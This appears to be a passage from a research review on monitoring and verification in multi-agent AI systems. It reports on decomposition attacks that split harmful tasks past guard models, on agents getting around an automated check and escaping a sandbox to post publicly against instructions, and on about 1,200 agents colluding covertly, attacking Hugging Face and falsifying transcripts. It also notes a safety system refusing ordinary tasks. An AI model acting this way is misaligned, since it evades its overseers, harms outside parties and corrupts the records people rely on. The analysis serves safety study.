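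Ding and colleagues also varied the size of the subtasks, this time keeping the total at 20 steps. They used 80 tasks on which the system with GPT-5 as orchestrator had caused harm at least once. GPT-5 refused 5 of them when each subtask was limited to two steps, 5 when the limit was five, 7 when it was ten, and 15 when it handed over the whole task as one subtask. In that last setting, it also made some tasks safe without refusing them, in one case by telling the operator to report a phishing email instead of following the email's directions.

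GPT-5 had the user's instruction in every setting, so access to the goal can't explain the difference. Ding and colleagues think having to describe the whole workflow at once makes the danger apparent. If so, an orchestrator that plans only a couple of steps ahead may never produce a global plan it could check. The effect is modest, though. Even with one large subtask, at least 63 of the 80 tasks drew no refusal from either model.

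Splitting tasks among agents also accounts for only part of the harm. Claude working alone had the user's full instruction and could see the screen, yet it still caused harm in 219 tasks. The multi-agent system caused harm in 59 more. In the tasks that involved running a project's setup scripts, neither Claude 4.5 Sonnet nor the more cautious Claude 4.5 Opus ever opened a script to see what it did. In other tasks, Opus had all the information it needed and carried on. It sent an abusive message after reading it, and it wrote a trading guide for a site it had correctly identified as a betting site. Knowing the plan would not have prevented any of these failures.

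### Subtasks that pass inspection

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests deliberate concealment, which was absent from OS-Blind. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, each of which a malicious user splits into three to nine innocent-looking subtasks, with an average of six. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and the falsification of audit records.

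Kothamasu and colleagues showed each subtask, without the overall task or the other subtasks, to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks as benign.

These figures are high partly because Kothamasu and colleagues designed the subtasks to look harmless and used the guard models to check that they did. When people checked a random sample of 150 subtasks, they agreed with each guard model's labels about 95% to 99% of the time, so the guard models were missing little that a reader would object to.

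Flagging 3% of subtasks might still be useful over a whole sequence. If the flags were independent, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.97⁶). But a monitor could act on a single flag only if honest subtasks set off the guard models much less often than 3% of the time. Otherwise it would also stop many honest users.

The agents that carried out the subtasks detected little more than the guard models did. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after each subtask, so the agent started each one with no memory of the earlier ones, much like a new subagent. Six of the seven agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when they received them whole. When they received the tasks in parts, they refused 5.5% to 16.6%, even though refusing any one part counted as a refusal. Those six agents fully completed at most 2.8% of the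 whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh, a smaller open model, refused few whole tasks and almost no split ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent had made a mistake with its tools.

DecompBench is close to a worst case for most multi-agent systems, because an honest orchestrator has no reason to make its subtasks look harmless. It also tests newer models than OS-Blind does, and these models also refuse much less when they see only part of the task.

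### Monitors that read the requests together

A separate monitor may do better than the agents because it can read the requests together and has no task of its own to finish. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into smaller requests. Others contain prompt injections, in which an email, web page or other tool result includes an instruction the user never gave. The set also includes harmless records for comparison.

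The table gives results for three monitors running on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Each had to flag no more than 10% of harmless records. A flag counts as "on time" if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the moment it carries out the goal.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split goals caught | Caught on time | Injections caught | Caught on time |
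| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Agent's latest message | The action in that message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation so far | The intent behind all the tasks | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the limit | – |
| Whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The monitor missed 22% of split goals when it read single messages, but only about 5% when it read the whole conversation. Nine models ran both the single-message monitor and the one that judges intent, and all nine separated harmful from harmless records better with the whole conversation. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same effect in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*. Pramod and colleagues took their split requests from that paper, so the two results are not fully independent. A single Gemma model also wrote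 the agent's side of every record.

The monitor that read one message did surprisingly well, given that no single message was supposed to reveal the goal. It did so because the agent often took a plainly harmful step, such as sending a phishing email, well before the last request. The individual steps in these records are therefore less innocent than the subtasks in DecompBench. On subtasks as harmless-looking as those, a monitor that reads one message would have less evidence, and the earlier conversation might matter more.

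The injection results show that more information can fail to help if the monitor looks for the wrong thing. Every record in that part of the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless records in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that looks for bad intent anywhere in the conversation therefore finds it in harmful and harmless records alike. On Gemma 4 it was little better than chance, and it couldn't get its false alarm rate below 63%. The monitor that read a single message did much better because it judged what the agent had done.

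The same problem affects agents that refuse. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful records up to the first harmful step, then had the agent decline to continue. Across nine models, the monitor that read everything and judged intent flagged between 82% and 99% of these records. The records did contain a harmful request, but the agent had rightly refused to carry it out. A supervisor who shut down subagents because of such alarms would mostly shut down the ones that had refused.

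Timing is harder to interpret. Most flags outside the window came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, and only one had no good reason behind it. Many supervisors would be glad to have the other warnings, so the "on time" column probably understates how useful the monitors are. But the figures also overstate the monitors' performance, because the alarm threshold was set on the same records used to measure false alarms. When Pramod and colleagues set the threshold on separate records, the single-message monitor on Gemma 4 was on time more often than the one that used the whole conversation to judge the latest action.

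Pramod and colleagues tested only single agents, but they extend the argument to subagents. If an orchestrator sends each request to a different subagent, a monitor that reads one subagent's record has the same limitation as one that reads a single message. They suggest monitoring the orchestrator's record, which contains every request it sent.

Having all the subtasks joined together did not make Claude more careful in OS-Blind, but this does not clearly count against the suggestion, because the two experiments differ in where the harm is. In Pramod and colleagues' records, the requests add up to a harmful goal held by the user. The user's goal in OS-Blind is innocent and the subtasks add up to nothing worse, so the danger becomes apparent only when someone compares the goal with what is on the screen. Claude also had to carry out the subtasks, whereas the monitors only had to rate suspiciousness.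 Finally, an orchestrator's full record normally includes the user's original instruction, which the joined subtasks lacked.

A monitor can combine only the records that its operator holds. If some of the subagents belong to another company, it can't see their part of the work.

### From single actions to trajectories at OpenAI

OpenAI has since changed its own monitoring for this reason. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after observing unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

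In one case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to obtain them. An automated check blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the check through a series of steps, none of which contained what the check screened for. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

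OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that they caught considerably more misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

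This is weak evidence that reading whole trajectories helped. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, in which the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The company had also retrained the model, partly to help it remember instructions during long runs, and had given users a better view of its actions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the quiet weeks that followed.

The severity ratings also deserve some caution. One case the safeguards missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage, but only because it timed out before it ran.

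In OpenAI's other main example, a monitor could have recognised the problem from a single post if it knew the user's instruction. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. But the instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. The post would have looked like a normal contribution to a public project to a monitor that didn't know about the Slack instruction, even if it had read the benchmark's rules.

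### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The most relevant case for a supervisor of many agents is one in which agents that were supposed to work separately began working together. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated it at OpenAI's invitation and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

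In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and many agents given one looked for a way to cheat. While doing so, they discovered they could leave messages for one another through shared software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

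OpenAI had not appointed an orchestrator for these agents, but one of them took on much of that role. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to that agent.

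A monitor that read one agent at a time would have struggled to understand some of this. Several agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. Some crashed or ended their own runs, which could look like ordinary failures from the actions in those runs alone. The reason was in the messages from the agents that had recruited them. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

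Seeing across agents also matters when a supervisor decides how to respond. Stopping one misbehaving agent would have left about 1,200 others in contact with each other. Stopping the most prominent coordinator would have removed about a tenth of the assignments. Closing the shared channel would have affected all the agents, but a supervisor would first have had to know that the channel existed and how many agents were using it.

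Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI putting that picture together afterwards, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts as well as the messages, far more than three people could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing from their data.

### Would a closer look at each step have been enough?

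OpenAI argues for reading whole trajectories on the grounds that single steps looked acceptable. The actions did look acceptable, but according to OpenAI, the model's reasoning and its comments to the user made clear that the steps were meant to get around the automated check. A monitor that read one step together with the reasoning behind it might therefore have caught the model without reading the rest of the run.

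OpenAI replaced a check on individual actions with a monitor that reads the whole run. If the whole run includes the model's comments and reasoning, the new monitor sees both more steps and more about each step. To separate the effects of these two changes, OpenAI would have to compare a monitor that reads single steps with their reasoning against one that reads the full sequence of actions without reasoning, and it reports no such comparison.

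The same doubt applies to the message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" A monitor told only that the agents were supposed to be isolated could have raised an alarm from that one line of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. They attribute this to the agents' belief that the group's research would be useful and to a general inclination to help their peers.

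In this case the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of actions. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all on a small scale. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. A monitor that read long sequences of actions but ignored the reasoning could therefore have been misled where the reasoning for a single step would have revealed the tampering.

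The investigation does not show whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents with better monitoring. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, not the company's planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope. A monitor working at the time might have overlooked the information they found in the records afterwards.

Two incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents state their intentions. Investigators are more likely to discover and understand misbehaviour when the agent has written an explanation, so agents that did similar things without mentioning them would be underrepresented among known incidents.

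OS-Blind offers some direct evidence on whether checking each step more closely prevents harm. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, a safety system that examines the current screen and the agent's reasoning at every step and intervenes when it detects a risk. They used 50 of the hardest tasks and two small open models, each working alone. MirrorGuard reduced the share of tasks ending in harm from 100% to 24% for one model and from 96% to 70% for the other. Closer checking can therefore help a great deal, but not reliably. It can also block legitimate work. In a separate test, the model with the better result refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks when running with MirrorGuard.

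Those models had the user's full instruction. When an operator receives only a subtask, its reasoning can reveal the larger purpose only if it knows that purpose or can work it out. In DecompBench, each subtask went to an agent that knew nothing about the others. The agent could honestly explain why it was carrying out its part, and a monitor that read every word would still not learn what the parts were for.

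## Does checking by an orchestrator catch subagents' errors?

Subagents also make honest mistakes. One may copy a figure from the wrong year or overlook a file, then report that it has finished. An orchestrator that reads the results before combining them may notice the mistake.

### The arithmetic of a central check

Suppose an orchestrator divides a task into n subtasks, and each subagent makes an error with probability p. The orchestrator catches a fraction d of the errors and has them corrected. An error then survives in any one subtask with probability p(1 − d), and all n subtasks come out sound with probability (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. The chance of at least one undetected error is therefore

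1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

With ten subtasks and a 5% error rate on each, the chance that at least one error remains is 40% without a check and 9.6% if the orchestrator catches 80% of errors. The same check offers less protection as the number of subtasks grows.

| Subtasks (p = 5%) | No check | Half of errors caught | 80% of errors caught |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 9.6% |
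| 30 | 79% | 53% | 26% |

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives the same formula and shows that when errors are rare, the check divides the failure rate by about 1/(1 − d). For d = 0.8 that would be a factor of five, compared with just over four in the ten-subtask example.

The formula assumes that subagents err independently, that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch any error, and that a single surviving error spoils the whole task. Independence is often doubtful for subagents that run on the same model. If all ten always make the same errors, the chance of failure without a check falls from 40% to 5%, but comparing their results won't expose the errors, so d could be close to zero.

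The formula also assumes that the orchestrator repairs everything it catches. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how often ten agents caught and repaired their own errors in command-line tasks. They caught 61% of their incorrect solutions on average (range 49% to 72%) and repaired only about half of those they caught. If an orchestrator did no better, d would effectively be about 0.3, and the chance of a surviving error in the ten-subtask example would be about 30%. An orchestrator might do better because it didn't make the mistake itself, or worse because it usually reads only a summary.

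### Single agents and teams on equal budgets

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems with an orchestrator get more tasks right. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, combining five architectures, six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One architecture is a single agent. In the independent architecture, three agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized architecture, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and cross-checks their outputs before combining them. In the decentralized architecture, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid architecture adds some messages between subagents to the centralized design.

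Every architecture had the same total reasoning budget, so the more the orchestrator used for reading and checking, the less remained for the task itself. The table gives average success rates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Kim and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
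| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Compared with a single agent, the largest gain was 80.8%, for centralized teams on Finance Agent, and the largest loss was 70.0%, for independent agents on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. All four kinds of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

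The centralized teams beat the independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, so the orchestrator helped. The exception, Terminal-Bench, is weak evidence either way because each configuration ran only 20 tasks there. But the centralized teams clearly beat a single agent only on Finance Agent. Elsewhere, the orchestrator mostly recovered some or all of the performance lost by splitting the task.

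Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would perform. It explains about 37% of the variation in performance across held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little. The full statistical model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer AI models it predicted the hybrid each time, and the hybrid was never best.

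Their main practical rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the term for whether extra agents help less on easier tasks does not pass their strictest test (p = 0.105). The term that does pass is the single agent's own score, which mainly reflects that some tasks are easier for everyone. The rule may still be right, but six benchmarks are too few to establish it.

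### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study also reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and that centralized coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of error rates, although Banu treats them that way when citing an earlier version of the study. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.87 times as high.

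In the 2026 revision, Kim and colleagues clarify that 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They estimated these factors by analysing the tokens in execution traces. They define a separate task-level factor, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows that ratio, calculated from their average success rates.

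| Architecture | Success rate | Trace-level factor | Task failures relative to a single agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

(Averaging the six benchmarks in the earlier table gives slightly different ratios, about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for centralized teams.)

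With an orchestrator, the share of tasks that failed fell from 63.0% to 53.7%, or by about a seventh. The fall in the trace-level factor from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests a larger reduction in damage, of about three quarters. However, the factor had no significant effect in the statistical model once Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures of coordination (p = 0.66). The data could hardly separate the effect of error amplification from other differences between architectures, because the model uses a single value of the factor for each architecture across all benchmarks.

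### What the orchestrator's check relies on

An orchestrator can catch an error because it knows the plan. For example, it can see that a subagent returned figures for 2023 when the assignment was to cover 2024. It can also compare results and notice that two subagents give different revenues for the same company. Or it may reread the work and spot a slip that any fresh reader would have seen. A reader without the plan could also catch such a slip by rereading, and could often compare the results too.

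Kim and colleagues break errors down in a way that gives some hints.

| Type of error | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Omits something established earlier | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicts itself or its premises | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulates numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Omissions fell the most with an orchestrator and numerical errors the least. This would make sense if the orchestrator catches errors mainly by comparing the parts with one another, because a wrong sum may look fine until somebody recalculates it. But the debating agents achieved most of the same reduction without an orchestrator, and it seems that reading one another's work was enough for this. Seeing the whole plan might account for the remaining two or three percentage points, but so might any other difference between the two designs.

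Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three developers' models, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, though only by two to five percentage points on 100 tasks. Still, if checking caught most errors, the strong orchestrators should have been able to make up for weak subagents, but they didn't.

Some orchestrators may not check correctness at all. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that the usual frameworks for coding agents confirm only that an agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished. This is by design, but it does harm when people treat "finished" as "verified". By contrast, *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes an orchestrator whose verifier can check an output's format, its completeness, and whether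 it agrees with the evidence the agents retrieved. The evidence check matters most for honest mistakes, because a wrong answer is often complete and correctly formatted.

VeriMAP, a system described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), directly uses the plan. Its planner writes a test for each subtask when it creates the subtask, either as a short program or in plain language. A coordinator runs the tests on the results, and retries or changes the plan if one fails. Writing the test first records what the planner wanted before it sees an answer that might change its mind. But each test covers only one subtask, so if one subagent works from a file that another has since changed, both outputs can pass.

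Comparison has a different weakness. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) analyzes it for nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same flawed evidence and are wrong far more often. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can check only some of the votes, and checking the close ones seems natural.

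| Which votes the verifier checks | Agents wrong 80% of the time on flawed evidence | Agents wrong 90% of the time on flawed evidence |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Close votes | 7.93% of verdicts wrong | 9.98% |
| Random votes | 9.06% | 9.41% |

Checking close votes is the better policy in the first column but the worse one in the second. When flawed evidence misleads nearly all the agents, the vote is lopsided, so the verifier skips the cases that most need checking. A verifier that picks the votes where checking should remove the most error does much better, with 6.73% of verdicts wrong in the 90% case, but this requires knowing how often shared failures happen and what they look like. Similarly, an orchestrator should give very little weight to agreement among subagents that all consulted the same outdated web page.

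None of these studies separates the effect of knowing the plan from the effects of comparison and a second look. *MAS-Loop* (2026) comes nearest, by varying what a judge of multi-agent systems sees. Some judges saw only a system's design (its roles, tools and the connections between its agents), while others also saw a record of how it ran. With only the design, a small model trained as a judge fell short of the best general-purpose models on both benchmarks. With the record, it matched one of them, a DeepSeek model, on one benchmark and slightly beat it on the other, but used about four times as many tokens. The record contained useful evidence that the design lacked. But a system's design isn't the plan for a particular task, and these judges assessed whole systems, not individual subagents' results.

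A direct test would give the same checker the same flawed results under three conditions: one at a time, all together, and all together with the plan. It would also need a fourth condition with an irrelevant plan of the same length, in case a longer prompt alone changes the checker's behaviour.

### Checks that fail

Cemri and colleagues developed a widely used classification of multi-agent failures in *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025). Kim and colleagues summarise it as 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement).

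One label in the verification group covers checks that took place but gave the wrong answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applied that label to 44 failed runs and traced where each error began. In 16 runs an agent made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it fabricated something. Six errors came from a corrupted handoff between agents, four from a misread observation and two from a defective brief. Catching each kind of error would have taken different evidence. A fabricated search result may fit the plan perfectly, so an orchestrator would have to repeat the search to expose it. The plan is more useful against a corrupted handoff, because it gives the orchestrator an idea of what should have arrived.

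In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. This gives some reason for hope, because missing evidence would be harder to remedy than evidence that was overlooked or ignored. But an orchestrator that receives only final summaries may never see the contradiction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that two remedies address most of the errors: a judge that works independently of the agents, and a fresh check of the environment, such as opening the file to see whether the change is there.

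Additional checkers are not necessarily independent. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, started with a single agent on command-line tasks and added agents two at a time. Their systems are pipelines without an orchestrator, in which each agent reads the earlier agents' summaries and chooses which agent goes next. The table gives the results with GPT-5-mini.

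| System | Tasks solved | Completion tokens, relative to a single agent |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Single agent | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Three agents, including a Tester | 34.1% | 2.0 |
| Five agents, including a Tester and an Approver | 34.8% | 2.4 |
| Seven agents | 31.5% | 4.2 |

The Tester seems to have helped, but the three-agent system also generated twice as much text as the single agent, which Sander and colleagues didn't give a matching budget. The gain was also much smaller when measured by the average share of each task's tests that passed, which rose only from 51.4% to 53.0%. The seven-agent system did worse largely because it ran out of time. It timed out about 50 times per run of the benchmark, compared with about three times for the single agent. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, extra agents made almost no difference.

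The Approver's job was to make a final overall assessment, partly in response to the verification failures Cemri and colleagues had described. It sent work back in only 19 of 257 runs with GPT-5-mini. The system solved only about 35% of tasks overall, so the Approver must have let many wrong solutions through. Sander and colleagues think later agents tend to accept earlier agents' framing of the task. Once the Tester has endorsed the Solver's interpretation, the Approver has little basis for rejecting it. The researchers recommend telling checkers to actively look for faults, but did not test whether this works. An orchestrator that wrote the assignment can check the work against the user's request rather than rely on the subagents' interpretation, which ought to help unless the orchestrator itself misread the request.

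### When a task shouldn't be split

Checking can only correct errors, and splitting a task can create more of them. Kim and colleagues give the example of crafting a wall in Minecraft, a task from PlanCraft. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team split this into three assignments: researching the recipe, checking the inventory and carrying out the crafting. The first two were pointless, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. In Finance Agent, by contrast, one subagent could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings and a third the effect on its operations. These subagents had little need to wait for one another.

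Banu attributes the difference to handoffs. When each step depends on the one before, a single agent has the previous step's result, but a new agent has only the previous agent's message, which usually loses information (a "garbling" in Blackwell's sense). Independent subtasks avoid this loss because subagents don't need to pass anything to each other. In one of Banu's illustrations, three independent eight-minute jobs take 24 minutes in sequence but ten in parallel, including two minutes to assign and combine them.

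The formula for undetected errors can include this loss. Suppose a sequence of n subtasks involves n − 1 handoffs, and each introduces a mistake that nobody catches with probability q. The whole task then succeeds with probability

(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten steps and a 5% error rate per step, as before, a single agent that never checks its work fails 40% of the time. A team whose orchestrator catches 80% of errors does better only if q, the rate of misunderstanding between subagents, is below about 4.5%. If the orchestrator's effective detection rate is the 0.3 calculated earlier, q must be below about 2%. A modest rate of misunderstanding is enough to cancel the benefit of a good check, even before counting the checks a single agent could make on its own work. PlanCraft fits this pattern. Splitting the work among independent agents lowered the success rate by about 40 percentage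 points, and using an orchestrator recovered only 11 of them.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a way to find where a task divides cleanly. They treat an agent's run as a graph, with an arrow from one step to a later one if the later decision would be noticeably worse without the earlier step. Some arrows are bridges, which would split the graph in two if removed. A bridge is a good place to hand work to a subagent, because only one piece of information has to cross it.

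Nobody has the complete graph until the task is over, so Yuan and colleagues' system, SAIGE, predicts bridges during the task and starts a subagent only when it expects one. They compared it with a single agent and with three general methods of splitting tasks. These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, each out of 100.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Three general methods | SAIGE |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
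| Command-line tasks | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a code repository from a description | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

Splitting hurt performance on both kinds of coding task and usually helped with research and everyday tasks. Results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar, so the pattern holds for much newer models than those in Kim and colleagues' study. Yuan and colleagues found fewer bridges in the coding tasks, as their theory predicts. However, they did not equalise budgets, and SAIGE generated nearly three times as much text as the single agent on the research reports, so some of its advantage there may come from the extra work.

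Allowing more subagents did not always help. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the score peaked at 71.8 with a limit of four agents and fell to 64.0 with a limit of six. The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, which would divide a task into about four parts.

Some of SAIGE's mistakes also mattered more than others. Scores relative to token use depended more on whether the predicted bridges were real than on how many of the real ones a system found. If the orchestrator misses a bridge, one agent works with a longer context than it needed, but if it splits the task where there is no bridge, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives, leaving the orchestrator with no result to check.

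## Does a monitor judge better when it reads more?

Blackwell's decision-maker uses an extra signal if it helps and ignores it if it doesn't. A language model that monitors a transcript may fail to do either. For example, evidence can appear in the transcript without affecting the model's verdict.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model approves bad work when it checks finished submissions. The study divided software and data tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier, and used operating-system permissions to keep each to its role. The executor changed the files but never saw the full requirements. The verifier could read the requirements and the executor's evidence. Verifiers still approved 49.4% of the submissions that an automatic grader failed. (The figure falls to 22.3% if it includes runs in which the verifier gave no verdict.) They made the opposite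 mistake less often, rejecting fewer than 19% of good submissions whichever model did the checking.

The researchers examined 384 of the wrong approvals. In some cases, the verifier had approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. In others, it had repeated the executor's claim to be finished without comparing the work with the requirements. More context would not have helped in these cases, because the verifiers weren't using what they had. All three verifiers were small models. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of the failing work, while Gemini 3 Flash approved 77%.

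People who check agents' work can go wrong in a similar way. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they missed defects because their checks could not have revealed them or because they misread the results. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

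### Why long records are harder to judge

One reason is dilution. Suppose a record has n steps, one of which contains an error, and each harmless step has an independent probability f of looking at least as suspicious as the error. The error then stands out from all the rest with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

If f is 5%, this is 66% for a record of 9 steps, 24% for 29 steps and 0.6% for 100 steps. The monitor in this example reads every step equally well. It does worse on long records only because they contain more harmless steps that it could mistake for the error.

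Real models also use long inputs less well than short ones. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, attribute this to a limit on how much information a model can carry across a long input. On this account, performance depends on the longest context that any one window has to handle, not the total amount of text. When they added descriptions of irrelevant tools to agents' contexts, agents that did everything in one context lost more accuracy than agents that delegated to subagents. These agents were carrying out tasks, not judging them, but a monitor has the same kind of context window. Some records are too long to fit in that window. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, had to strip repeated messages from their transcripts before their judges could read them.

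A third difficulty is that the agent under review wrote much of the record. If it deleted a test, the transcript may also contain several paragraphs arguing that the test was obsolete, and a monitor that reads them may be persuaded.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers have studied these problems most closely in failure attribution, where a model reads the record of a failed run and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

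Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs. About two-thirds come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled separately for each question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The rest come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialised subagents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and recorded which agent caused each failure, at which step, and why. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run.

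Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for GPT-4o to look for the mistake in a run's log. It could read the whole log at once, check each step in order and stop at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows the results when GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the original question.

| How the model reads | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
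| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent. It was the worst way to find the step, but the evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it look. On the long runs, 8.8% and 3.5% are five and two runs out of 57. On the short runs, none of the methods beat a random guess. The difference is more convincing when GPT-4o had the correct answer. Reading step by step then found the right step in 25.5% of the short runs, compared with 12.5% for reading the whole log.

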